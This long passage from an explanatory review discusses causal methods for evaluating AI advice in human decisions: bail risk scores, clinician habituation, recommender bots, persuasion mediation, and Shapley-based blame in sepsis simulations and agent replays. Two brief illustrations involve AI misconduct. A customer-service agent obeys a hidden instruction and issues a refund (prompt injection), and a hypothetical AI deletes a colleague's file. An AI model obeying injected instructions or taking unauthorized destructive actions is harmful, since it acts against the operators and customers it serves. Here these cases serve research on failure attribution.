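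Ben-Michael and colleagues need no such data. They count a decision as an error if the judge gives a signature bond to someone who then commits a new crime, or demands cash from someone who would have committed none under a signature bond. The second kind of error can't be observed in a single case, but random assignment lets researchers estimate whether it became more or less common. In the counts that Imai and colleagues published, 52.4% of people received a signature bond and committed no new crime when the judge had no scores, compared with 53.1% when the judge had them. The proportion of people who would commit no crime under a signature bond should be the same in both groups, so this rise of 0.7 percentage points implies an equal fall in unnecessary cash bail. Signature bonds followed by a new crime fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. The total error rate therefore fell by just under two points,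 but the standard error is nearly four points. Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise find no significant improvement.

The trial never let the algorithm decide alone. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, illustrates the difficulty this causes with an example from lending. If loan officers approved a loan that an algorithm would have refused, the records show whether the borrower repaid, but if they refused a loan it would have approved, there is no repayment outcome to record. The lender can only calculate the best and worst cases, by assuming that all of those applicants would have repaid or that none would.

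In Dane County, bounds of this kind still showed that the algorithm alone would have demanded unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. That analysis covers only about 40% of the trial's cases. Elsewhere, having a human in the loop has not always helped. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) pooled studies and found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. Those studies predate current AI systems.

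The assumption that the scores have no direct effect could also fail. A judge might tell someone their score, and that person might then behave differently. The scores might also change release conditions that the analysis leaves out, such as monitoring. That effect would still run through the judge, but an analyst who recorded only the bail decision would count it as direct. The same mistake arose in the trading example when the graph left out the market makers.

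### How advice changes the people who receive it

In Dane County, the same judge heard cases with and without scores. Months of reading scores could have changed how the judge approached cases without them, and comparing the two groups would then no longer measure the difference between having the algorithm and never having had it. Imai and colleagues tested for this carry-over and found no evidence of it, but the test may have been too weak to detect it.

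Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, build their method around this problem. They too assume that advice affects a patient's outcome only through the clinician's decision, which rules out a direct effect. They instead separate the effect of the clinician having advice now from the effect of having had it before.

Suppose we could see how often clinicians would make the right decision about their fiftieth patient under four arrangements:

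| | No advice on patient 50 | Advice on patient 50 |
|---|---|---|
| No advice on earlier patients | 70% | 80% |
| Advice on all earlier patients | 63% | 76% |

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects, which in this example are:

- The *global effect* compares advice on every patient so far with no advice at all: 76 − 70 = 6 points.
- The *immediate effect* compares advice for the first time now with no advice at all: 80 − 70 = 10 points.
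- The *habituation effect* compares advice on every patient so far with advice for the first time now: 76 − 80 = −4 points.
- The *skilling effect* compares losing the advice now, after having it on every earlier patient, with never having had it: 63 − 70 = −7 points.

Write $Y_t(p,c)$ for the average outcome at decision $t$, where $p$ is 1 if the clinician had advice on all earlier patients and 0 if on none, and $c$ is 1 if there is advice on the current patient. The global effect is always the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, because the middle case cancels:

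$$Y_t(1,1) - Y_t(0,0) = [Y_t(0,1) - Y_t(0,0)] + [Y_t(1,1) - Y_t(0,1)].$$

The 6-point effect can also be split by going through the other corner of the table, which gives −7 points from lost skill and 13 points from the advice on the current patient. If the system went down for a day, the hospital would see performance fall by 13 points and might conclude that the tool had improved care by that much. The tool improved care by only 6 points, and the other 7 points of the fall come from skill that clinicians had before the tool arrived and have since lost.

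The split depends on which part comes first, as in the trading example. But here an experimenter can produce all four cases by giving and withdrawing advice at different times, so the split needs no cross-world assumption.

Together, the effects can show what to change. If advice does harm at first but helps with practice, clinicians probably need training before they use it on real patients. If it helps at first and the benefit then fades, they may have started to accept bad advice or to ignore good advice. The global effect can also change over time for reasons unrelated to the tool, such as a different mix of patients or more experienced clinicians. These also affect clinicians who have never used the tool, so they show up as a change in the immediate effect.

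Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial to estimate all four effects. One group of clinicians has advice throughout and another never has it. Other groups start without it and gain it at staggered times, and the rest start with it and lose it at staggered times. With five periods, this takes ten groups. In any period after the first, comparing clinicians who have just gained advice with those who have not yet had any gives the immediate effect, and comparing them with those who have had it all along gives the habituation effect. Data from clinicians who have just lost advice are used to estimate the skilling effect.

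Trials that randomise each decision separately, as in Dane County, can get even the global effect wrong. Suppose an algorithm is right 80% of the time, and long use makes clinicians 20 percentage points more likely to agree with it. By Wang and Baiocchi's formula, a long trial that shows advice on half of the decisions would understate the global benefit by 6 points, because its clinicians come to rely on the tool less than they would with constant use. The staggered design avoids this bias, but its estimates are noisier. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing reliance, it estimated the global effect more accurately than randomising each decision only when there were at least about 175 clinicians, or about 3,700 if reliance grew a quarter as much.

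Few existing trials are that large. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials published between January 2023 and June 2026, and half had 89 decision-makers or fewer. In every trial, some people used the algorithm more than once, but only 51 of the 274 addressed how its effect might change with use. An AI tool did the searching and screening and one person checked the data, so the count is approximate, but a few errors would not change the finding that most trials left this out.

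The framework covers a fixed algorithm that recommends a single action, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that remembers its user. By the fiftieth conversation, both the user and the chatbot's behavior have changed, and a trial that only switches the chatbot on and off can't show which of these changes affected the outcome.

### Platforms where people and algorithms adapt to each other

Someone may watch partisan videos on YouTube because the site recommends them, or the site may recommend them because that person watches them. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024), Hosseinmardi and colleagues separated these two possibilities with automated accounts. Each bot first watched the videos that a real user had watched, so that YouTube would treat it like that user. One bot then kept watching what the user had actually watched, while "counterfactual"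 bots chose among the recommendations by fixed rules.

On average, the bots that followed the recommendations watched less partisan material than the real users had, and the gap was largest for the users who watched the most partisan material. When bots with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside each video lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos, while homepage recommendations changed more slowly. The results apply to YouTube as it was then, and recommendation systems have changed since.

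The bots choose videos by fixed rules, so the comparison leaves out any effect the recommender has by changing a viewer's preferences. The real viewing histories also reflect years of earlier recommendations, which may have helped form the users' tastes. The comparison would attribute choices based on those tastes to the users.

On some platforms, the operator may not know which users are people. *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems* (Overman, Shirani and Bayati, 2026) estimates how a change to a platform affects its human users when some accounts belong to AI agents. The method starts with a probability that each account is human, which might come from a bot detector. It works without classifying individual accounts, because the average response of a large group depends only on the group's average probability.

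Suppose a new feature raises average daily activity by 5.5 minutes in a group that is 90% human and by 3 minutes in a group that is 40% human. If the effect depends only on the mix, the feature must add 6 minutes for humans and 1 minute for AI accounts. Accounts also influence one another, so Overman and colleagues fit an equation that predicts each group's activity from the proportion of accounts with the feature and everyone's activity in the previous period. They then project average human activity with the feature on every account and with it on none.

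The resulting estimate includes effects that reach humans by any route. If the feature makes AI accounts post more and people then spend longer reading, the estimate includes that extra time. The model cannot separate it out because it does not let an account's influence depend on whether the account is human. The fitted equation also gives every group the same average influence from other accounts, although the paper's assumptions allow humans and AI agents to react differently. If they do, the projection will misjudge how much of the effect reaches humans.

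Overman and colleagues tested the method on a simulated platform where language models played both the humans and the AI agents, and it accurately recovered the effect on the simulated humans. This supports the statistical method, but real people may not influence one another in the way the method assumes.

### When nobody assigns the mediator

An experimenter can withhold a printout from a judge, but cannot directly assign a belief or a feeling to someone talking with a chatbot. Studies of persuasion therefore often randomise the AI, measure a possible mediator afterwards, and use regression to estimate how much of the AI's effect ran through that mediator.

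Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, did this with an AI system that helps people write stories about how a policy problem might affect their own lives. One experiment, with 1,007 participants, concerned cuts to science funding. The other, with 894, concerned cyberattacks on satellites. Control groups either read an expert's story about the same topic or used the AI to write about something unrelated. The proposed mediator was closeness, meaning how relevant the risk felt to the participant's own life. In standard deviations of support for the policy, the estimates were:

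| Topic and control group | Total | Direct | Indirect, through closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding, expert's story | 0.16 | −0.01 | 0.17 |
| Science funding, unrelated writing | 0.10 | −0.23 | 0.33 |
| Satellites, expert's story | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Satellites, unrelated writing | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.54 |

Random assignment supports the total effects, though the 0.10 is small enough to be chance. The split into direct and indirect effects is much less certain. In the second row, the AI raised closeness by 0.80 standard deviations compared with unrelated writing, and participants who felt one standard deviation closer to the issue supported science funding about 0.41 more. Multiplying these gives the indirect effect of 0.33, and subtracting that from the total of 0.10 gives the direct effect of −0.23.

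The 0.80 comes from randomisation, but the 0.41 is only a correlation between closeness and support. People who already valued science may have reported more of both. Participants also answered both sets of questions in the same sitting, so their support may have affected how close the issue felt. If these problems accounted for half of the 0.41, the indirect effect would be 0.16 and the direct effect −0.07. If the true effect of closeness on support were 0.12, there would be no direct effect. The −0.23 therefore gives little reason to think that the AI reduced support for science funding by some other route.

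Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates do not establish causal mediation. They calculate that a hidden common cause could explain the indirect effects away only if it created a correlation between the unexplained parts of closeness and support of about 0.40 in the science study and at least 0.56 in the satellite study. This makes some positive indirect effect more believable, but gives much less support to the particular sizes in the table.

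The estimates also change with the reference action, as the two science funding rows show. A second experiment that randomised closeness would help, but it is hard to make a risk feel closer without telling people something new about it. Even then, the natural effects would depend on a cross-world assumption.

### What a human response contains

A design that measures the whole effect through a person may still combine several kinds of influence on that person. In Dane County, the judge's printout listed the scores, a recommendation, and the criminal history and age from which staff had calculated them. The judge may have been responding partly to this convenient summary of the facts, which a clerk could have supplied without an algorithm. A third group of cases, in which the judge saw the facts but no scores, would separate the effect of the summary from that of the algorithm's output.

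The effect of medical advice in a trial depends on both the quality of the advice and clinicians' willingness to take it. Wang and Baiocchi propose focusing on decisions where the clinician agrees with the advice only if they see it. If seeing the advice never makes a clinician disagree with it, the average benefit in these decisions is the effect on outcomes divided by the effect on agreement. If advice improves outcomes by 6 points and raises agreement by 20, for example, each change of mind improves the outcome by 0.3 on average. Comparing this average between new and habituated users shows whether habituation changed how often the advice persuaded clinicians or the kind of cases in which it did.

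In the two writing experiments, participants accepted only 4,068 of the AI's 23,496 suggestions. They wrote much of each story themselves and supplied most of its emotion. Participants who accepted more of the AI's text did not feel closer to the issue or support the policy more, although the amount they accepted was not randomised. Some of the AI's measured effect may therefore come from people persuading themselves. Comparison with the control group can't rule this out, because its members wrote about unrelated topics and never spent several minutes imagining the risk in their own lives. Adding a group that wrote about the same risk without the AI's suggestions would show how much those suggestions contributed.

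## Tracing an effect through people over many steps

Trials like the one in Dane County compare averages over many cases, but after one patient dies, a hospital wants to know whether another choice would have saved that patient, and through whose actions. This is hard to tell when an AI and a clinician have taken turns treating the patient, because each one's decisions depended on what the other had done and how the patient had responded.

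Triantafyllou and colleagues developed a method for such cases. Their sepsis example, in which a clinician can override the AI's treatment, now runs over many rounds, and the patient's condition changes after each. The analyst takes the record of a failed case and picks one round in which the AI recommended treatment C. The method estimates how much of the effect of recommending treatment E instead would have come through the clinician's decisions from then on.

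### Why blocking arrows misleads

A path-specific effect seems suitable here. The analyst could let the clinician see E while the patient receives C, and keep the AI's later recommendations as they actually were. Any effect would then have to start with the clinician's reaction to E.

Two invented cases show what goes wrong. In both, the AI recommended C, the clinician allowed it, and the patient died but would have lived if the AI had recommended E.

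- In the *takeover case*, the clinician pays no attention to the recommendations and takes over whenever the patient becomes critical. E would have caused a crisis, and the clinician would have responded with vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. Vasopressors at that point would have saved the patient after either treatment.
- In the *deferral case*, the clinician never overrides the AI, and E is simply the better treatment.

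| Measure | Takeover case | Deferral case |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect of E | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific effect, patient receives C | 0 | 0 |
| Path-specific effect, patient receives E | 1 | 1 |
| Clinician-specific effect | 1 | 0 |

If the patient receives C, the path-specific effect is zero in the takeover case, even though the clinician would have saved the patient. The clinician would have reacted only to the crisis, and blocking the arrow from the recommendation to the patient prevents the crisis. Restoring that arrow doesn't let the analyst distinguish the two clinicians either, because the effect is then 1 in both cases, even though the clinician in the deferral case would have done nothing.

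Another problem with holding the AI's later recommendations fixed is that the clinician may react to them too, so fixing them changes what the clinician would do.

### Three worlds

The last row of the table is an agent-specific effect, meaning the effect of an action that reaches the outcome only through the later actions of chosen agents. Its definition uses three versions of events:

1. In the *alternative world*, the AI recommends E and everyone reacts naturally, including the AI in later rounds. The analyst notes what the clinician does.
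2. In the *actual world*, the AI recommends C and everything happens as recorded.
3. In the *mixed world*, the AI recommends C and repeats its recorded later recommendations, but the clinician makes the decisions noted in the alternative world. The patient's condition responds to this mixture.

The clinician-specific effect is the patient's chance of survival in the mixed world minus the result in the actual world, which is zero for a patient who died. In symbols, write $\tau$ for the record, $A_\tau$ for the AI's recorded later recommendations and $H_E$ for the clinician's decisions in the alternative world. With $Y=1$ for survival, the effect is

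$$P(Y_{C,\,A_\tau,\,H_E}=1 \mid \tau) - P(Y=1 \mid \tau).$$

This works like a natural indirect effect, except that the mediator is one person's whole series of decisions, and the other agents repeat their original actions. A path-specific effect uses only two worlds, so it cannot combine a clinician who responds to the AI's changed later behavior with a patient who receives the AI's original treatments.

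The mixed world can include medically strange treatment. In the takeover case, the clinician gives vasopressors to a patient who never had the crisis, and they happen to help. If they helped only after E, the patient would die in the mixed world and the clinician-specific effect would be zero, even though the takeover was essential to the rescue in the alternative world. The rescue would then depend on the treatment and the takeover together, like the 0.10 that was part of neither natural effect in the trading example. So a clinician-specific effect of zero doesn't show that the clinician's response was irrelevant.

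To estimate the effect, a program draws values consistent with the record for all the noise terms. It replays the case with those values and E, and saves the clinician's decisions. It then replays the case with the same noise, the original treatment C, the AI's recorded recommendations and the clinician's saved decisions, and checks whether the patient lives. Triantafyllou and colleagues repeated this 100 times for each effect and averaged the results.

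### What the record leaves open

Drawing noise that fits the record requires a model of how the noise works. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, neither records nor experiments can determine the average agent-specific effect when the outcome comes more than one step after the action. The patient's condition is a recanting witness because it must take its value after E for the clinician's decisions and its value after C for the outcome.

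They avoid this problem by assuming *noise monotonicity*. For each variable, the analyst lists the possible values in some order and assumes that a higher noise value never moves the variable to an earlier place in the list, whatever values its causes take. The versions of the trading example that used one random number for each variable have this property. If the noise terms are also independent of one another, the analyst can calculate agent-specific effects from records.

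However, Triantafyllou and colleagues also show that a noise-monotonic model can reproduce the probabilities of any decision process of this kind, whichever order the analyst chooses. Data on those probabilities therefore can't show that the assumption is wrong. When a variable has only two values, the order makes no difference, but with three or more it can decide the answer. Suppose a clinician chooses among three responses with these probabilities:

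| | Wait | Give fluids | Give vasopressors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommends C | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| AI recommends E | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The AI recommended C and the clinician gave fluids. If the order is wait, fluids, vasopressors, the noise must have been between 0.5 and 0.8. After E, every value in that range leads to vasopressors, so the clinician would certainly have switched. If the order is fluids, wait, vasopressors, the noise must have been between 0 and 0.3, and the clinician would certainly still have given fluids.

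Doses of one drug may have a natural order, but the treatments in the sepsis simulator are combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation, which have no obvious order. An analyst could avoid choosing an order by reporting a range. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) calculates bounds for how a state would have changed after a different action. For the clinician in the table, the chance of switching to vasopressors could be anything from 0 to 1.

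### Tests on simulated agents

The first test was a game in which six agents move through a network of nodes in four steps and try to finish with two agents on each of three final nodes. All of them follow the same rule, except that each moves at random between 5% and 30% of the time, depending on the agent. Triantafyllou and colleagues took 500 failed games and looked for single moves that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.75. They found 854 and calculated the effect of each through every possible group of the other five agents.

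The researchers had written the game, so they knew the correct answers. Errors of up to 0.05 in the agents' assumed probabilities of moving at random reduced accuracy only slightly. Assuming the wrong order for the moves up, down and straight often caused large errors, but assuming the exact reverse of the correct order caused only small ones, as the theory predicts. Reversing an order mirrors the noise and leaves every counterfactual unchanged, so the remaining error probably came from averaging only 100 samples.

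The second test used the sepsis simulator, which describes a patient by four vital signs and whether they have diabetes. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or leaves hospital earlier. An algorithm worked out the best treatments for both the AI and the clinician. However, the AI learned from a slightly distorted version of the simulator that made antibiotics look more effective and vasopressors less effective, which gave the clinician a reason to override it. A number called the trust level set how often the clinician accepted the AI's treatment.

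For each trust level, the researchers took 100 failed cases and kept every alternative action, by either the AI or the clinician, with a total effect of at least 0.8. This gave 9,197 actions. At a trust level of 0.6, close to 40% of the AI actions also had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. In those cases, the patient would probably have survived the round in which they died even if the AI had given the same treatments, as long as the clinician had acted as they would have after the alternative action.

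The researchers selected actions that would have made a large difference in cases that ended badly, so the 40% does not apply to the AI's recommendations in general. It does show that a large total effect can be a poor guide to whether the AI's own treatment was at fault.

The average clinician-specific effect fell as trust rose and reached zero when the clinician always deferred. The path-specific effect in which the patient receives the alternative treatment stayed positive even then, as in the deferral case. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that their measure could therefore show how much a clinician trusts an AI. A hospital could learn much of this by counting how often the clinician overrides the AI, so the result is more useful as a check that the measure gives sensible values.

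Nobody knows the correct noise model for the sepsis simulator, so the researchers repeated the analysis with five randomly chosen sets of orders. The averages followed the same trends each time. That is reassuring for claims about many cases, but an inquiry into one death needs the figure for that death, which can change a lot even when the average stays the same.

### Dividing the effect between agents and the patient's condition

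An agent-specific effect measures one part of the total and leaves the rest unexplained. In a follow-up, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, divide the whole effect of an action. They first separate the part that runs through everyone's later actions from the part that runs through changes in the patient's condition:

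$$\text{total effect} = \text{effect through agents} - \text{reverse effect through states}.$$

To measure the reverse effect, the analyst starts from the alternative world, where everything has responded to the new action. The analyst then removes the action's direct effect on the patient, keeps all the later decisions, and sees how much the outcome changes.

Their example is a simulated patient whose treatment failed. At step 10 the AI recommended antibiotics with ventilation, and the clinician accepted. The action they change here is the clinician's: overriding the AI and giving antibiotics with vasopressors would have succeeded with probability 0.82. If the clinician had accepted the recommendation but everyone had later acted as they would have after the override, the chance of success would have been about 0.374. This is the effect through agents, and it includes the later actions of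 both the AI and the clinician. Going back from 0.82 to 0.374 gives a reverse effect of −0.446. Subtracting it gives

$$0.82 = 0.374 - (-0.446).$$

By this formula, later decisions account for 45.6% of the effect and the patient's condition for 54.4%. This split depends on which part the analyst switches first, as the human share did in the trading example. The formula includes any interaction between the treatment and later decisions in the state effect, so the 45.6% could be higher or lower if the analyst added the treatment first.

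#### Sharing the agents' part

The next step is to divide the 0.374 between the AI and the clinician. Measuring an agent-specific effect for each and adding them up doesn't always work. If a patient survives only when the AI recommends a new drug and the clinician orders closer monitoring, changing either one's actions alone achieves nothing, so both separate effects are zero even though the two changes together save the patient. If either change would be enough, each separate effect equals the full joint effect, and their sum is twice the joint effect. Across 8,728 selected actions in the sepsis simulator, Triantafyllou and colleagues found that the sum of the separate effects could differ from the joint effect by as much as 95%.

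They therefore use Shapley values, which come from game theory. An agent's Shapley value is the average of what the agent adds to the effect over every order in which the agents could join. Suppose switching only the clinician to their alternative actions raises survival by 0.1, switching only the AI raises it by 0.2, and switching both raises it by 0.6:

| Order of switching | Clinician adds | AI adds |
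|---|---|---|
| Clinician, then AI | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| AI, then clinician | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| **Average** | **0.25** | **0.35** |

The shares always sum to the joint effect, and an agent who never adds anything gets zero. Two agents who always add the same amount as each other get equal shares. An agent's share depends only on what that agent adds, and it never falls when those amounts rise. A 1985 theorem shows that no other way of dividing the effect has all these properties. This makes the division principled, but the shares hide the interaction between agents. An agent who adds 0.25 in every order gets the same share as the clinician here, who adds 0.1 or 0.4 depending on what the AI does.

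The method divides the state part among the steps according to how much knowing the noise at each step would reduce uncertainty about the size of that part. In the example, it attributes nearly all of the state part to the patient's condition at step 13. This score shows that step 13 matters most for predicting the effect, but not that anyone could have changed the outcome then.

#### A proposal about blame

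Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest scaling blame by these shares. A clinician can be expected to predict how a treatment will affect a patient, but perhaps not how an unfamiliar AI will respond to the change. In their example, the clinician would bear 73.5% of the blame for the action at step 10 instead of all of it. This implies that the AI's later responses account for 26.5% of the total effect, or about 0.217, and the clinician's own later decisions for about 0.157.

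Whether such shares should settle blame is a moral question. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) objects that methods based on Shapley values tend to blame agents too heavily for contributing more to an outcome. However, *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration* (Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg, 2024) found that people judging simulated driving cases considered how much each agent had actually contributed, as well as what would have happened otherwise. The 73.5% figure itself depends on the assumed noise model and on switching the agents' actions before the patient's condition.

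#### A planner with no share

The other test of the decomposition used a small grid world. A version of the language model Llama 2 told two software actors which objects to pick up and where to deliver them. In the original run, both delivered pink objects. The researchers then made the second actor disobey and pick up a green object. In response, the model sent that actor to the green delivery point. The team earned 30 fewer points for its deliveries but lost fewer points along the way, so its total rose from 183.2 to 199.0.

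In this run, the effect through agents and the ordinary effect through states did not add up to the total effect, but the formula with the reverse effect gave the correct total. That formula must hold, because its two parts are defined so that the mixed world cancels out. The run is therefore a test of the code more than of the theory. The estimates also matched exact values that the researchers calculated separately.

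The first actor had no share of the effect through agents because it would have behaved the same either way. The planner changed its instruction but also had no share, and the whole effect was attributed to the second actor. In the mixed world, a new instruction does nothing if the actor still follows its old route, and the new route works whatever the instruction was. The whole effect was also attributed to the second actor when the researchers changed the planner's earlier instruction instead.

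Shapley shares therefore show whose actions carried the effect to the outcome, but not who prompted those actions. If an AI's risk scores affect a defendant only through a judge, any change in the AI's later advice would get no share, even if the judge followed the advice every time. The same is true of a chatbot that acts only by persuading its user.

### Clinicians who are not programs

In all the sepsis results, the clinician was a programmed policy whose trust level stayed the same regardless of the patient's condition. The results test whether the method gives sensible answers about agents whose rules are known, but they provide little evidence about real clinicians.

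Real physicians change how often they override an AI according to what it recommends. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 38 intensive-care physicians each saw six sepsis cases in a simulated ward, with a mannequin, a nurse played by a researcher, and an invented AI system. The physicians said they would stop the AI's treatment, if it were about to start automatically, for 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. The unsafe doses were extreme, so physicians might miss subtler errors more often. A clinician-specific effect should measure this kind of difference, which a single trust level would leave out.

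Physicians can also do more than accept a recommendation or replace it with the treatment they would have chosen anyway. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 critical care physicians written cases chosen to be difficult. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose a plan that experts rated optimal in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 47.1% for unaided physicians, a difference that could be due to chance. Always following the AI would have produced an optimal plan in only 31.8% of decisions.

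Many physicians had adapted the advice. When the recommendation was poor, 38.8% of decisions were one step away from it on a grid of fluid and vasopressor options, compared with 25.5% for unaided physicians. When it was good, decisions one step away were much rarer than among unaided physicians. A simulated clinician would need to copy this behavior before a hospital could learn much about its staff from the simulation's mixed world.

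A few physicians in that study wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient, and one felt watched. An agent-specific effect that compares one recommendation with another would leave this out if the physician felt equally watched in both worlds. The effect would include it only if the reference action were no advice at all.

The decomposition assumes that each agent keeps the same policy throughout, but people may change theirs as they use an AI repeatedly. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) reports that people in a bargaining game kept using an AI to draft offers over three rounds but used it less and less when deciding whether to accept one. A policy estimated from the first round would have given misleading predictions for the third.

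Hospital records may also violate the assumption of independent noise. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) points out that the sickest patients receive different treatments for reasons that the records only partly capture. A clinician might override the AI because a patient looks grey, and that unrecorded sign might also predict death. The analysis would then wrongly attribute some of the illness's effect to the clinician's decision.

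A simulated ward could reproduce the three worlds more closely than records can. Researchers could let a physician treat a simulated patient after the AI recommends E, then rerun the simulation with treatment C, keeping the physician's decisions and the random numbers the same. This would show exactly what happens to the simulated patient in the mixed world. But the researchers would also need the same physician's decisions in the original case with C, and a physician who has already seen the case will not treat it afresh. Using different physicians for the two runs would give averages, not what one physician would have done.

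### Replaying language-model agents

Language-model agents are easier to rerun than people because a developer can restore an agent to an earlier state, with no memory of what happened later. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of teams of such agents, traces causal methods for finding out why a team failed to a line of research that includes Triantafyllou and colleagues. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses Shapley values to divide responsibility among the agents.

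*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool that finds the step where a single agent went wrong. For example, a customer-service agent might read a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund, decide to obey, and issue it. The tool goes back to a chosen step, lets the agent decide again, and runs everything forward many times to measure how often the failure recurs.

Rerunning the agent from one step also redraws every later random choice. An early step that had nothing to do with the refund can then seem to matter, because rerunning from there gives the agent another chance to make the crucial decision well. Shah's tool picks the latest step at which deciding again still makes a clear difference. In a small artificial model where the agent failed only if two steps both went wrong, the tool estimated their Shapley values at 0.44 and 0.45, close to the correct value of 0.455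 for each.

These are total effects of a step. Shah notes that isolating a step's direct effect would require the same random numbers in the original run and the rerun, which is hard once the two conversations diverge. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) makes the random numbers explicit by modelling how a language model picks each word. The model adds a separate random number to the log-probability of every possible word and picks the word with the highest total, a procedure called Gumbel-max sampling. An analyst can then change the user's request and keep the same random numbers.

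Even here, the noise model affects the answer. If the clinician's three responses in the earlier table were words, an agent that wrote "fluids" after C would have a 77% chance of writing it again after E under Gumbel-max sampling. Under a noise-monotonic sampler, the chance would be 0% or 100%, depending on the order of the words. Each word's overall probability is the same under all these samplers. With a software agent, the developer can at least look up which sampler it used and record its random numbers.

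The agent's surroundings are harder to restore. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), another survey, notes that hidden state, irreversible operations and changing online services can require information that a text log does not contain. Shah's demonstrations replace real tools with mock versions for this reason. If a customer replied to the agent partway through, the rerun would also need the customer's reply to a message they never received. A language model could stand in for the customer, but the estimated effect through the customer would then depend on how well the model imitates them, just as the sepsis results depend on the programmed clinician.

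## When people cancel, duplicate or complete what the AI does

An AI may delete a file that a colleague then restores, or send an order that a colleague was about to send. In both cases its total effect on the final outcome is zero, though few people would say that the AI did nothing. The four cases below test whether splitting the effect by path better captures what the AI did. In each, the AI acts ($a=1$), the reference action is doing nothing ($a=0$), and $h$ is 1 if the person acts. The equations have no noise, so they determine every counterfactual.

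| Case | Person's act | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Cancelling:* the AI deletes a file and a person restores it | $h=a$ | File missing: $y=a(1-h)$ |
| *Backup:* the AI sends an order that a person would otherwise have sent | $h=1-a$ | Order sent: $y=\max(a,h)$ |
| *Overdetermined:* the AI and a person each tell a server to shut down | $h=1$ | Server off: $y=\max(a,h)$ |
| *Joint:* the AI proposes a payment and a person approves it | $h=a$ | Payment made: $y=ah$ |

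The natural direct effect fixes the person's conduct at what it would have been under the reference action. Fixing it at what it actually was gives $Y_{1,H_1}-Y_{0,H_1}$, which Weinberger (2019), in *Path-Specific Effects*, calls the necessary direct effect. The necessary indirect effect is $Y_{1,H_1}-Y_{1,H_0}$, which Robins and Greenland named the total indirect effect.

| Case | Total | Natural direct | Necessary direct | Natural indirect | Necessary indirect |
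|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Backup | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Overdetermined | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

As in the trading example, the total effect equals the natural direct effect plus the necessary indirect effect, and also the necessary direct effect plus the natural indirect effect.

### The deleted file

If the AI deletes the file and the person behaves as if it hadn't, the file is missing, so the natural direct effect is 1. The person's response then takes the outcome back to 0, an effect of −1. The natural indirect effect is 0, not −1, because restoring a file that nobody deleted changes nothing.

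Money works differently because thefts and gifts add up. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a hacker who steals a sum from Bob, whose colleague then gives him the same sum. Both versions of the direct effect equal the loss, and both versions of the indirect effect equal the gift.

Philosophers have debated cancelling since the 1970s, using the example of birth-control pills and blood clots. The pill raises the risk of clots directly but lowers it by preventing pregnancy, which can also cause clots. If these effects balance, the pill leaves the overall risk unchanged. Hitchcock distinguished the pill's net effect, through all routes together, from its component effects along particular routes. The pill can therefore prevent clots overall while promoting them along one route. Similarly, the deletion has a component effect on the loss of the file but no net effect.

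Weinberger objects that Hitchcock doesn't explain how component effects relate to net effects. In some models, a component effect is a controlled direct effect, and Hitchcock doesn't say which value to hold the mediator at. Natural and necessary effects explain the relation because, when paired correctly, they always add up to the net effect.

However, Weinberger warns against treating these sums as a division into separate contributions, a point that *Path-Specific Discrimination* (2022) repeats for studies of discrimination. A path-specific effect describes a causal tendency, and it can be large even when the outcome never happened. For example, the 1 in the cancelling row refers to a file that stays missing, although the real file came back.

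If the ten minutes without the file did damage, it is simpler to add a variable for whether the file was missing during that time. The deletion's total effect on that variable is 1, so there is no need to separate paths. The colleague's lost time could also have its own variable.

### A person in reserve

In the backup case, the natural direct effect is 0 because the person would have sent the order anyway. But the person actually sent nothing. If we hold that fixed and remove the AI's order, no order goes out, so the necessary direct effect is 1.

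In *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* (2001), Hitchcock used this second comparison to build a test for the causes of single events. The analyst picks one path from the action to the outcome, holds every variable off that path at its actual value, and checks whether changing the action still changes the outcome. If it does, the path is active and the action is a cause. The AI's order passes this test, which matches the ordinary view that the order went out because the AI sent it.

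The same rule gives no direct effect for the deleted file, because the restoration is held fixed and the file is there whatever the AI did. Fixing the person's conduct as it would have been under the reference action reveals the effect of the deletion but hides that of the order, and fixing it as it actually was does the opposite. An audit that reports only one direct effect will therefore miss one of these cases.

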